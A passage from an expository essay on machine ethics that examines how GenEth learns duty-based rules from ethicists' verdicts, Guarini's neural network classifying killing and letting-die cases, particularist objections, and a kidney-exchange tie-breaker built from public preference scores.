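Case 2 adds a positive example, (0, 2, −2), and a negative one, (0, −2, 2). The program starts again from the lowest bounds, but now no single clause will work. A clause that covers both positive examples can't have a bound above 0 for collision, 0 for lane or −2 for autonomy. Any such clause also covers (0, 0, −2), the negative example from case 1. When the program raises the bounds far enough to exclude both negative examples, it therefore loses the positive example from case 2. It keeps the clause it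 has, adds a new one with all its bounds at −2, and raises these until the new clause covers case 2 but neither negative example. The rule now says that an action is preferable if either of these is true:

- the lane differential is at least −1 and the autonomy differential is at least −1
- the lane differential is at least 1

The same procedure runs again after each new case. Case 3 introduces the speed limit and harm, but the rule already gives the right verdict and so doesn't change. After all six cases, the rule has five clauses:

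- the lane differential is at least 1
- the collision differential is at least 1
- the harm differential is at least 1
- the speed differential is at least 1 and the harm differential at least −1
- the lane, autonomy, speed and harm differentials are all at least −1

The last clause leaves the driver in control when no other duty gives the car a reason to take over. Under the fourth, the car prevents speeding unless the driver may be speeding to save somebody. A driver can trace each clause to the cases it covers, so if she objected to being slowed down, she could look up case 5 and dispute its verdict.

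### Repairing a contradiction

The medication reminder example in the earlier GenEth paper shows more clearly how features arise than the driving example, which lists them almost as if they were obvious.

The ethicist first enters a case in which a patient refuses medicine and will come to harm without it. She judges that the robot should notify the overseer. She enters harm as the feature that explains this, since harm is present if the overseer isn't told. The program infers a duty to minimize harm and prompts her to confirm it. It gives the duty the smallest useful range, −1 to +1.

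She then enters the comfort medicine case, where the robot should not notify. She names benefit as the relevant feature. The preferable action lacks it, so the program infers a duty to *minimize* benefit. The ethicist rejects that, and the program records a duty to maximize benefit instead.

The preferable action is now worse on benefit and no better on any other duty. GenEth requires a preferable action to do better on at least one duty. Widening the range for benefit would not help, so the program prompts the ethicist for a feature that favours not notifying. She enters respect for autonomy, then adds it to the first case as well.

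The rule learned from these two cases does not use benefit, so the program prompts the ethicist for a case in which the preferable action scores higher on benefit. She enters one in which the medicine would eliminate debilitating symptoms and the robot should notify. Because benefit ranges only from −1 to +1, this case has the same levels as the comfort case but the opposite verdict. She can resolve the contradiction by changing a verdict, adding a feature or widening a range. She widens the range for benefit to −2 to +2 and gives the large benefit the higher score. The program then learns the three-clause notification rule that the Andersons compare with their earlier rule.

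In a fourth case, the benefit is again small, but the patient doesn't respond at all when the robot reminds him. The ethicist thinks the robot should notify, although the levels match those of the comfort case. This time she adds a feature called interaction, which is absent if nobody learns that the patient isn't responding, and the program adds a duty to maximize it.

This partly answers the objection that the method is a top-down theory in disguise. MedEthEx's designers would have had to notice a missing duty themselves, whereas GenEth finds the two cases that its current list of duties can't tell apart. The best example is the duty of interaction, which the ethicist had to add because of a case. It isn't one of Beauchamp and Childress's principles, and the Andersons' earlier reminder system didn't include it.

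But the program detects only that something is missing, and the ethicist decides what it is. A utilitarian could have entered the patient's peace of mind where the Andersons' ethicist entered autonomy. With the same levels, the program would have learned the same rule under a different name. The ethicist could also have decided that a silent patient may be ill, and scored the fourth case as one of possible harm. The three-clause rule would then have given the right verdict without a new duty.

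The program also cannot reject a bad feature. If an ethicist judges two similar cases differently only because one patient was rude to the robot, the program will report a contradiction, which she can resolve by adding rudeness as a feature. The Andersons expect ethicists to agree about which features matter, and keeping rudeness out would depend on that agreement.

The dialogue is also better at adding duties than at removing them. The Andersons say that an ethicist can delete a redundant feature, but when benefit played no part in the rule, the program asked for a case that would give it one. The ethicist supplied one easily, since she already believed that benefits matter. The exercise was meant to rediscover the three duties from the earlier work, and both she and the Andersons already knew them. It therefore shows that the dialogue can lead to that list, but not that someone without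 the list in mind would arrive at it.

### What GenEth still assumes

In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) still require a foundation in ethical theory before any learning starts, and they call Ross's approach "ideal". So they left the list of duties open but had already chosen the kind of theory it would belong to.

GenEth itself is less tied to Ross's theory than they are, because the form of its rule also allows other views. A utilitarian could enter net good as the only feature, and the program would learn to prefer the action with more of it. Somebody who thinks that no benefit can outweigh a violation of rights could also get a suitable rule, if her cases led to clauses that all required the preferred action to respect rights at least as much as the alternative.

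GenEth still requires each feature to count in one direction only, an assumption some philosophers reject. As in MedEthEx, rules consist of lower bounds, so doing better on a duty can never count against an action. Even one of GenEth's own duties, to maximize interaction, can't express that a little contact with a robot may be good for a patient while constant contact may be a nuisance. The ethicist would have to enter the nuisance as another feature, perhaps as a violation of autonomy.

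GenEth also requires its user to judge like cases alike. In the 2021 interview by Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson describes consistent and impartial treatment of like cases as what machine ethics can offer. Few ethicists would object to this requirement. But GenEth treats two cases as alike if they have the same levels on the features named so far, and the ethicist can always name another feature.

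The Andersons call time and probability "meta-features", which affect the levels of features without being features themselves. They leave both out of the scheme, to be handled by whatever part of the system works out the levels. They suggest that probability might one day apply to the clauses too, so that a clause based on a narrow majority of ethicists would be less certain than one based on a large majority.

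Hooker and Kim name GenEth among the systems that rest on moral intuition. Removing the fixed list of duties strengthens this objection, because GenEth now depends on ethicists to name the features as well as to judge the cases. But it can also make a disagreement more precise. The Andersons say that it reveals whether ethicists disagree about which features are present, their degree or their relative weight. Hooker and Kim's own dispute with the Andersons over the comfort medicine is about degree, because they disagree about how to score autonomy.

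### A pedestrian in the lane

None of the six driving cases involves a conflict between staying in the lane and preventing harm. In cases 4 and 6, where someone is in imminent danger on the road, the Andersons specify that the driver can't change lanes.

Suppose she can. A pedestrian has stepped into the road, the next lane is clear, and the driver is heading straight on. If the car takes over and swerves, it prevents harm but leaves the lane and overrides the driver. Each duty scores +1 when an action satisfies it and −1 when an action violates it. The differentials for taking over are then −2 on lane, −2 on autonomy and +2 on harm, so taking over is preferable under the clause that requires a harm differential of at least 1. But leaving the driver alone has differentials of +2, +2 and −2, so it is also preferable, under the clause that requires a lane differential of at least 1.

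The printed rule therefore ranks each action above the other. The Andersons don't discuss this case, but the result follows from their rule by simple arithmetic. The same happens whenever there is a conflict between two of the three duties that have their own clause, for example if the car can miss a child only by hitting a hay bale. The scales used in the six cases allow 18,225 combinations of differentials, and the rule ranks each action above the other in 12,995 of them, about 71%. Many of these combinations would never arise on a road, so this is not an error rate. But it suggests that the verdicts in the six cases settle little about how to weigh the five duties.

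Reading a double ranking as a tie is no better, because the car may then either swerve or hit the pedestrian. That reading has some support, since the Andersons describe their starting rule, which is true of every pair of actions, as treating all actions as equally preferable. But in the earlier GenEth paper, they treat a simple version of the problem as a fault. After one case involving a single duty, the program requires a differential of at least −1, so it ranks each of two equally good actions above the other. They call this an inconsistency and correct it by raising the bound to 1.

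They use that example to explain why verdicts on untested cases are provisional, and would presumably say the same about the pedestrian. They acknowledge that the driving rule comes from relatively few cases and doesn't cover every way its duties can interact. More cases would refine it.

The example supports this reply. After four cases, the rule had only three clauses and would have left the driver in control in cases 5 and 6, letting her run somebody over. The last two verdicts corrected the rule. A verdict on the new pedestrian case would correct it again, since the program could add a minimum for harm to the clause about the lane. GenEth also requests cases that involve combinations of duties missing from the rule, which might have prompted the ethicist to think of the pedestrian case.

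The method can repair each fault once somebody finds it. That may be good enough for a tool that helps ethicists work out a principle, but not for a car, which may encounter the case before an ethicist has considered it. The repair also comes from a new verdict, so the judgment that a pedestrian's life matters more than keeping to a lane comes from that verdict rather than from the learning. Five duties form ten pairs that can conflict, and the violations can also differ in severity.

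The Andersons' preference for general rules makes the problem worse. They fault decision trees, another method of learning rules from examples, because a tree trained on the same driving cases covers fewer untested examples. But covering more examples helps only if the extra verdicts are right. A more cautious rule would leave many pairs unranked, so a designer could see where to add cases.

### The test with five ethicists

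To evaluate GenEth's rules, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about four kinds of dilemma: medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They call this an Ethical Turing Test because it compares a machine's answers with a person's. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions, so without her the rate of agreement is 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. On every question, most of the five ethicists agreed with the program.

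About 60% of the questions came from the training cases. The program could hardly get these wrong, because it had built its rules to fit them. Agreement on them still shows that other ethicists share the verdicts the project started from, which matters because the Andersons rely on consensus. The most contested dilemma was the one from MedEthEx about refused treatment, on which the team had assumed other ethicists would agree.

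The new cases are a better test of the rules. One involves a driver who is mildly exceeding the speed limit. If mild speeding scores 1 where great speeding scored 2, the car should take over under GenEth's rule. The six training verdicts didn't require that. GenEth could have fitted all six with a rule that required a speed differential of at least 3 for taking over and lowered the speed minimum in the last clause to −3. Under that rule, the car would have left the mild speeder alone. So if the Andersons scored the case this way, the learner's bias determined the answer, and the fact that most of the ethicists endorsed it would be real evidence for the rule.

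The only other new driving question was about a driver braking for a hay bale with nobody behind. Neither question involved a conflict between staying in the lane and keeping somebody safe, so the test could not have revealed the double ranking.

The questions also described the dilemmas in ordinary language, so an ethicist could agree that a robot should notify the overseer without thinking that interaction is a duty or that autonomy is at stake. The test therefore supports the verdicts much more than the list of features behind them. The Andersons believe that agreement would rise if they reworded the questions to emphasize the relevant features more. It might, but the new wording would also lead the ethicists towards the project's description of each case.

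### From a dilemma to a robot's whole day

A version of the GenEth paper appeared in the robotics journal *Paladyn* in 2018. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) described the wider approach in both a simulated and a physical robot.

To choose what to do, the robot works out the current duty levels of every action open to it, sorts the actions using the principle and carries out one from the top of the list. Anderson and Anderson stress that the principle selects the best available action rather than only forbidding bad ones. It can therefore lead a robot to help somebody. In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson adds that the principle should govern all the robot's actions, however trivial, so that the robot never has to work out whether a situation is an ethical one.

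Sorting actions is much harder for the learned rule than the reminder dilemma, which has only two actions. A robot that can also recharge, fetch a book or alert a nurse has to compare each of these with the others, and an ethicist may never have judged most of the pairs. The rule must also order the actions consistently. If it ranked fetching the book above alerting the nurse, and also the reverse, the result could depend on which comparison the program made first. The ethicist would need cases that set the robot's different tasks against one another, as well as cases about each task.

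### A later system that starts from codes of ethics

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, use ILP for a different purpose, which is to learn detailed ethical rules for customer-service chatbots. They start from existing codes of ethics, which contain general principles such as honesty and confidentiality but no intermediate rules for applying them. A trainer gives the system facts about particular cases and an ethical evaluation of each. The system learns detailed rules from these examples and its background knowledge, then adds them to the chatbot's existing knowledge base.

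Suppose the code requires honesty and a chatbot tells a customer that a product is good for the environment. The code alone doesn't settle whether this is misleading. If the trainer marks several such answers as unethical, the system might learn that a chatbot shouldn't make an environmental claim when the company has no evidence for it.

GenEth learns whether autonomy or benefit should prevail, but somebody has to tell it that a given action violates autonomy. Dyoub and colleagues' system addresses the vagueness of moral terms by learning something closer to what counts as a violation. Its rules can also refer to relations between things and allow for exceptions, which is hard to do with a list of lower bounds.

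The fixed part of Dyoub and colleagues' system is larger and easier to see than GenEth's. The system starts with a code of ethics and background knowledge. ILP systems of this type also usually need a designer to specify which terms may appear in a learned rule, so without a term for evidence, the system can't learn the rule about environmental claims. Dyoub and colleagues accurately call their approach a hybrid. They also say that ethicists should approve automatically generated rules by consensus. An ethicist reviewing GenEth's driving rule might well have noticed that one clause favors staying in the lane whatever happens to people.

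### The five questions asked of GenEth

The ethicist who enters the cases chooses the considerations, and the program prompts her when her verdicts conflict, but she may still choose badly. Ross distinguished basic duties from those that derive from them, but GenEth treats every feature as basic. Staying in the lane and keeping to the speed limit matter mainly because they prevent collisions and harm. As separate duties, they count even when they prevent no harm, which is how staying in the lane came to be weighed against a pedestrian's life.

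The program proposes a direction for each duty, and the ethicist confirms or corrects it. Her correction about benefit shows that her judgment overrides the data. The designers decided that every duty must have a single direction.

The program sets the smallest range it can, and the ethicist widens it when needed. She also places each action on the scale. In the driving example, letting the driver hit a person scores −1 on harm, while letting the driver brake and be hit from behind scores −2. The six verdicts don't depend on that difference, but the verdict might depend on it in a later case that set the driver's safety against a pedestrian's.

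In practice, whoever is using the program enters the verdicts, though they are supposed to express a consensus of ethicists. The four outside ethicists mostly agreed with the results, but they saw the questions only after the program had learned its rules.

Dominance and the learner's bias decide the cases nobody judged, as in MedEthEx, but only when the rule favours one action. When two clauses favour opposite actions, GenEth has no way to choose between them until an ethicist enters another case.

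## Guarini's neural network, which is given no duties

The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained neural networks to classify acts of killing and letting die as permissible or impermissible. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and training adjusts the connection strengths, called weights, until the outputs match the trainer's verdicts. Guarini supplied cases with verdicts but no duties or duty levels, so his network should be closer to a purely bottom-up learner than anything the Andersons built.

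In *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), Guarini says he wanted to understand how people reason about ethics. In particular, he wanted to examine a suggestion by Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism. Dancy thinks people can tell right from wrong without moral principles, and that neural networks might show how they learn to do it.

### Jack, Jill and 326 cases

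Guarini described his first experiment in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports that the network learned from 22 cases. For example, "Jack kills Jill, innocent lives are saved" counted as permissible, but "Jack kills Jill, Jack makes lots of money" did not. The network then classified 38 further cases relatively well, but it could become biased towards men or women unless the training set showed Jack and Jill doing exactly the same things.

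Guarini's *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013) describes a larger set of simulations. The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and one output unit. It receives a case one phrase at a time, each phrase coded as a list of numbers. For "Jill kills Jack in self-defence", the code for "Jill" goes in first. The network copies the resulting hidden values to the context units, which feed them back to the hidden units when the code for "kills" arrives. This repeats for each remaining phrase. The target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

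The network's vocabulary covers two people, two acts (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267.

Guarini compared two training methods. In the first, the target stays at zero until the network has received the whole case. In the second, which he calls subcase training, the network learns to classify the case as each phrase arrives. Subcase training was always faster, and some networks couldn't learn their cases without it, so he used it for all the 2013 simulations. But it requires more moral judgement from the trainer, who has to decide the right verdict on an unfinished description.

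### What the network learned about killing

Some of the cases resemble an example by Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake to find that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson compares this with a pregnancy that results from rape, because in both cases force has made one life depend on another. Some people reply that disconnecting yourself only lets the violinist die, whereas abortion kills.

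In Guarini's training set, letting someone die to escape an imposed burden was permissible, and killing someone for the same reason was impermissible, with four cases of each. The test set contained 33 more of each, and the network classified all 66 by the same pattern.

To find out how, he examined the hidden units. Each case produces 24 hidden values, which make it a point in 24-dimensional space. He used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary most, and found that the main direction separated permissible from impermissible cases. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a case towards the impermissible end. Self-defence, escape from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end.

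Guarini also tested the network on incomplete cases. It classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible. He then replaced the verb with a code the network had never received and added freedom from an imposed burden, and the network classified the result as permissible. He infers that killing counts against an act and freedom from a burden counts in its favour, even when both are present. He says he never trained the network directly on cases as short as "Jack kills Jill". But the first result is less surprising if subcase training attached a verdict to those words at the start of longer cases.

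In one case of killing to escape a burden, the network's output was "impermissible", but its hidden values were closer to those of the permissible cases. Guarini attributes this to freedom outweighing killing in the hidden layer and killing outweighing freedom at the output. Each consideration counts in the same direction at both stages, but its weight changes.

Guarini describes this by distinguishing two kinds of moral standard. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard, we can deduce that any killing is wrong, whatever else is true. As a contributory standard, it means only that killing counts against an act. The Andersons' duties are contributory standards, and the decision principle their program learns is a total standard. Guarini's network seems to have acquired contributory standards from verdicts alone.

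That would support the idea that the directions of duties can come from cases, but the evidence is modest. Guarini calls the analysis preliminary. He had also argued for a position between extreme generalism and extreme particularism in *Mind, morals, and reasons* (1996), long before he interpreted this network as an example of that position. And the phrases he gave the network already named the things that people find morally important.

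### The choice of inputs

Guarini acknowledges that he gave the network the features it needed. He imagines two cases, "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey", which share no words. A person may recognize that both acts violate someone's autonomy, but a network with no input for autonomy can't use that similarity.

The trainer's choice of verb can change the network's verdict. The network classifies disconnecting the violinist as permissible if she describes it as allowing him to die, and as impermissible if she describes it as killing him. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* discusses a case that is hard to describe as either. Your financial adviser wrongly believes that you want to make a donation that would save a life, and you phone to stop him on his way to make it. Whoever enters this case has to decide whether you killed someone before the network can classify what you did.

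Guarini therefore chose the considerations, much as the Andersons did. But his network learned both their directions and their relative weights, whereas the Andersons' system learned only the weights.

### What the fixed part buys

MedEthEx's four clauses fit in a short paragraph. Guarini's network has 792 connection weights (8 × 24 + 24 × 24 + 24) if every context unit connects to every hidden unit, as is usual in this design, and reading them one by one would explain very little. To display 14 of the 24 dimensions, he drew each case as a cone whose position, size, tilt and colours stood for different quantities. The cones show general tendencies, but a doctor who disagreed with a verdict could not find the part responsible and trace it to a training case, as she could with MedEthEx.

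The fixed part also reduces the number of cases a learner needs. Using dominance, MedEthEx could settle most of its cases from four verdicts. Its designers had also left the patient's name and sex out of the duty levels, so the learned rule couldn't treat Jack and Jill differently, although a doctor still could when judging whether each patient's refusal was autonomous. By contrast, Guarini's first network had to learn from matched cases that it doesn't matter who does the killing.

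More data doesn't guarantee that a network will learn such things. *Can a Machine Learn Morality?*, from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, reports a test of Delphi, a later and much larger neural network for moral questions. The psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked Delphi whether he should kill one person to save 100 others, and the answer was that he should. When he changed the number to 101, the answer was that he should not. Dominance rules out this pair of answers if saving an extra person never lowers an action's score.

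Guarini and Benko (2016), in *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, compared two networks that classify moral situations. One network, whose results could depend on the order in which information arrived, learned better than the other and coped better with noise. Order effects are a less desirable property, but a designer who removed them might also lose some of these advantages.

### Revising a verdict

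Guarini concluded from the 2006 experiment that particularists may underestimate the importance of certain kinds of principles. The network could classify cases, but it couldn't state a principle or give a reason for revising a verdict. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, attribute this difficulty to the network's lack of reflection and explicit representation.

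Suppose someone permits disconnecting the violinist but condemns abortion after rape, and then begins to doubt that she should treat the cases differently. She has to identify the difference between them and decide whether it matters. If she decides that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't matter when someone has imposed the burden by force, she has stated a principle. The network's hidden values may show that the two cases are similar, but they don't show whether she should permit the abortion or condemn disconnecting the violinist.

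Guarini suggests that a second system could extract the network's standards and reason about them explicitly. The second system might describe those standards wrongly, as people sometimes do when explaining their own judgements. His proposal would give the network a readable principle, which the Andersons' programs already have.

This network is hard to revise, much like the fixed codes that critics of top-down design call rigid. To teach it about autonomy, Guarini would have to redescribe the relevant training cases and train it again. He doubts that this resembles human learning, because a new concept can suddenly change how a person sees old cases. GenEth's ethicist also had to add autonomy to an earlier case, but with only a handful of cases she can do this quickly and then compare the old rule with the new one. With a network, the only way to find out which other verdicts have changed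 may be to run all the cases again.

### Dancy's holism about reasons

A rule that people can read and revise may still have the wrong form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates Dancy's holism about reasons with a funny remark. Its humor may be a reason to make it in one situation, a reason not to make it in another, and irrelevant in a third. According to atomism, the opposing view, a feature that counts for or against an act in one case counts in the same direction in every case.

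Ross rejected only a general rule for weighing duties, so his view counts against the rule that the Andersons' programs learn. Dancy's view also counts against the assumptions the learning starts from, because he denies that each duty always counts in the same direction.

Holism is the view that any consideration *could* count differently in another case, which is compatible with some considerations counting the same way in every actual case. A designer could therefore accept holism and still argue that preventing harm always counts in favour of reminding a patient to take medicine. She would need to defend a claim like this for each duty and each domain.

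Guarini argues that a more extreme holism would make learning impossible. If the fact that killing counts against an act in one case were no evidence of how it counts in the next, a learner could only memorize the verdict for each case. Dancy avoids this by allowing considerations to count for or against an act by default, unless the context reverses this. Any learner that generalizes must rely on some regularity between cases, and the dispute is over whether that regularity requires each consideration always to count the same way.

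### Pleasure, and pleasure in cruelty

Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but many people think that pleasure in cruelty counts against it. Suppose a prison has a comedy that its audience would enjoy. It also has a film of a prisoner being flogged, and some people would enjoy watching him suffer. The prison should show the comedy but not the flogging, even though the prisoner would never find out.

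Pleasure is 1 if the audience enjoys a film and 0 otherwise. The table gives the differentials for the right action, first with one duty to maximize pleasure and then with two duties that replace it.

| Choice | Right action | Maximize pleasure | Maximize other pleasure | Minimize pleasure in suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | show it | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Flogging | don't show it | −1 | 0 | +1 |

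With one duty, no rule can fit both verdicts, because the comedy makes +1 a positive example and the flogging makes it a negative one. Adding the prisoner's suffering as a feature doesn't help. The flogging is over, so his suffering is the same whether or not the prison shows the film, and it cancels out when the program subtracts one action's levels from the other's.

The ethicist could instead add respect for the prisoner, which is greater if the film stays in the drawer. The program could then learn that respect outweighs pleasure, which fits both verdicts. But suppose the prison must show the film either to people who would enjoy it or to people who would watch unmoved. Suppose also that both showings are equally disrespectful. If the rule ranks one showing above the other, it must favour the audience that enjoys the suffering, because its clauses set only minimum values. The rule therefore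 can't represent pleasure making an act worse, only something else outweighing the pleasure.

Splitting pleasure in two solves the problem. A network with hidden units can represent the reversal without the split, because one input can change the effect of another. Some utilitarians would deny the reversal, because they count even cruel pleasure as good and object to cruelty because of the harm it causes.

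### Can a better description remove every reversal?

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that holism doesn't rule out moral principles. A principle can specify when a consideration counts, for example that pleasure is a reason for an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a similar reply, which replaces "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence".

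This answers anyone who argues directly from holism to the conclusion that there are no principles. But the new description has to be informative. As *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* points out, if "murder" means wrongful killing, nobody needs to deny that murder is always wrong. "Innocent pleasure is always good" would be equally empty if "innocent" meant only that the pleasure counts in an act's favour. "Pleasure in someone's suffering" is better, because we can often tell whether it applies without first deciding what is right.

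But there may be further exceptions. A chess player may enjoy her opponent's frustration, and a victim may be satisfied to see her attacker punished. If those pleasures aren't bad, the ethicist needs another distinction. McKeever and Ridge think a finite, manageable set of rules can capture what practically wise people follow. Tsu, in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, disputes this in a limited defence of particularism.

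Whether people can read the rule depends partly on its length. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for people to use in conscious reasoning. He notes that the Andersons' medical rule is surveyable but covers a very limited domain. A computer might use a principle that fills a thousand encyclopaedia volumes, but nobody could check it the way a doctor can check four clauses.

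Even if a good description always exists, somebody has to find it, and in GenEth the ethicist must. If she thinks of separating pleasure in suffering from other pleasure, she has done the difficult moral learning herself. The program would still make a nontrivial contribution by learning how to weigh the new duties against others.

The ethicist may also do some of this work when she scores a case, without adding a feature. *Problems for Hard Moral Particularism* gives the example of a promise to pick up a friend who turns out to be planning a terrorist attack. The reason to keep the promise disappears. If she gives the promise a score of 0, the rule will work, but only because she has already decided that the promise doesn't count.

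### Do weights stay constant?

A consideration can always count for an act, or always count against it, and still matter more in one case than in another. In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan criticizes a common way of arguing from pairs of cases. Philosophers compare a killing with an otherwise identical case of letting someone die. If the killing seems worse, they conclude that the distinction between killing and letting die matters in every case, and if the distinction makes no difference in some other pair, they conclude that it never matters. Both arguments depend on the assumption that each factor adds a fixed amount to the moral status of an act.

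Kagan's counterexample is self-defence. Killing an innocent person seems worse than letting her die, but killing an attacker to save your own life may be no worse than letting him die for the same reason. Suppose that killing scores −10 and letting die −4. If self-defence adds 12, the totals are 2 and 8, and the difference is still 6. If self-defence multiplies the scores by 0, both become 0. The judgement that both acts are permissible fits either calculation, since 2 and 8 could both count as permissible. Kagan needs the stronger judgement that killing the attacker is no worse than letting him die.

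Guarini offers cases on the other side. A large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and everyone inside will die unless he moves. In one version they must kill him to get out, in another they must wound him gravely, and in a third they need only ask him to exert himself. Even if all three acts are permissible, the killing seems much more like the wounding than like the request. Guarini explains this by saying that killing and wounding still count against an act even when saving lives outweighs them.

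Both examples are compatible with his weaker kind of contributory standard, which fixes only whether a consideration counts for or against an act. Other facts can make the consideration stronger or weaker. For example, planning might make killing bank tellers worse, but count less against killing in a just war if it keeps the killing within the laws of war.

Pontier and Hoorn found that constant weights were not enough for a medical program that chose between accepting a patient's refusal and trying again. They weighted autonomy at 1, non-maleficence at 0.74 and beneficence at 0.52. When a patient refused a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds, accepting scored about −0.3 and trying again 0.76, but the ethicists favored accepting. The weighted sum could not produce that verdict, so the designers wrote a special rule by hand that adds 2 to the score of any action that fully respects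 autonomy. This has the same effect as raising the action's autonomy score from 1 to 3.

The Andersons' clauses don't give a duty a constant weight, because their training cases for refused treatment ruled that out. But the clauses keep part of the assumption Kagan criticizes, because they rely on subtracting one action's duty levels from the other's. If both acts are in self-defence, any score for self-defence cancels out. Killing an attacker rather than letting him die then has the same differentials as killing an innocent person rather than letting her die, if everything else is equal. An ethicist who thinks the difference between killing and letting die matters only for the innocent person would have to add a separate feature, such as killing an innocent.

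### The five questions asked of Guarini's network

Guarini chose the considerations when he chose which acts, motives and consequences to use as inputs. He included who acts, which the Andersons left out, but the network had no input for the probability of an outcome or the victim's wishes.

The network received codes for "kills" and "in self-defence", but nobody specified the direction of their effects in advance. Training on the verdicts determined how they affected the output. On this question, the network is much closer to a bottom-up system than is GenEth, which requires every duty to have one direction.

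A phrase is either present or absent, with no scale of duty levels, so Guarini set any differences of degree when he worded the phrases, as in the suffering of "many innocents". The network learned how much each phrase mattered.

Guarini also chose the verdicts for the training cases. Some were controversial, such as the verdict that killing to escape an imposed burden is impermissible. The Andersons would have left such cases out because ethicists disagree about them. Guarini says he takes no side on the moral question, which is reasonable when the aim is to study how classification works, but a machine trained on these verdicts would give answers that favor one side.

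For cases nobody judged, the network's answer depends on its trained weights, which depend on the training cases, the codes for the phrases, the number of hidden units and the training method. Readers can't sort the network's 267 test verdicts by what decided them, as they can with MedEthEx's, because the network has no dominance assumption and its learner's bias is spread across all the weights.

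## Kidney allocation with considerations and weights from the public

Guarini chose his network's considerations himself, and GenEth's list came from an ethicist. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked members of the public which considerations should count. They then learned from a second group how to rank patients who differ on those considerations. They call their method a hybrid and hope that a list from the public is less arbitrary than one a designer takes from a moral theory.

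Their system works on kidney exchanges. A patient who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate one but isn't compatible. In an exchange, two or more such pairs swap donors, and a program looks for the swaps that give the most patients a kidney. Often several sets of swaps tie. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both, so one patient of type B misses out. The standard program picks between those two patients arbitrarily. Freedman and colleagues wanted people's moral judgements to break the tie.

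### From the public's suggestions to three attributes

The researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each named four attributes that a policy for allocating kidneys "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories. The team discarded attributes that the US system already used, such as medical compatibility, and those that more people wanted to exclude than include, which left eight categories.

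| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health affected by behaviour | 53 | 5 |
| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

The team kept the first three categories because support dropped sharply after them. But these numbers partly measure what came to people's minds. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably helped put it first, and Freedman and colleagues accept that many more people might have endorsed criminal record if asked about it directly. The list would also have been different if the team had ranked the categories by the ratio of supporters to opponents. Age and expected future each had eight supporters for every opponent. By that ratio, attitude and expected future would both have come ahead of general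 health.

The researchers then gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Drinking therefore represented all unhealthy behaviour, even for people who had suggested diet or drug use as a consideration.

### From choices to scores

Three attributes with two values each give eight patient profiles, which form 28 pairs. Each person in a new group of 289 chose which patient in every pair should receive a single kidney, for a total of 8,092 choices.

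To turn the choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest. If profile *i* has score pᵢ and profile *j* has score pⱼ, the probability that a randomly selected person chooses *i* is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The fitting procedure finds the scores that best match the observed choices. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the highest score to 1.

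| Age | Drinking | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | past cancer | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | past cancer | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | past cancer | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | past cancer | 0.003 |

According to the model, about 81% of people would choose the first profile over the second, since 1 / 1.236 is about 0.81. These scores measure how widely people share a preference, and Freedman and colleagues warn against reading them as anything more. The scores don't show that people think saving the first patient is four times as important. If everyone thought the first patient only slightly more deserving, everyone would choose him, and the gap between the scores would be enormous.

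If youth, rare drinking and good health all count in a patient's favour, the ranking of 19 of the 28 pairs is unsurprising, because one patient is at least as well placed in every respect. In the other nine pairs, each patient has an advantage the other lacks. Here age mattered more than drinking, and drinking more than past cancer, but drinking and cancer together outweighed age. About two thirds of people would choose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank over a 30-year-old who drank more and had had cancer. Unlike MedEthEx's verdicts, this ranking fits constant weights, for example 4 for age, 3 for drinking and 2 for cancer.

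The Bradley-Terry model can also handle disagreement, by representing the split between opposite verdicts on the same pair as a probability. Inductive logic programming can't fit a rule to such verdicts.

### Who gets a kidney when the scores break ties

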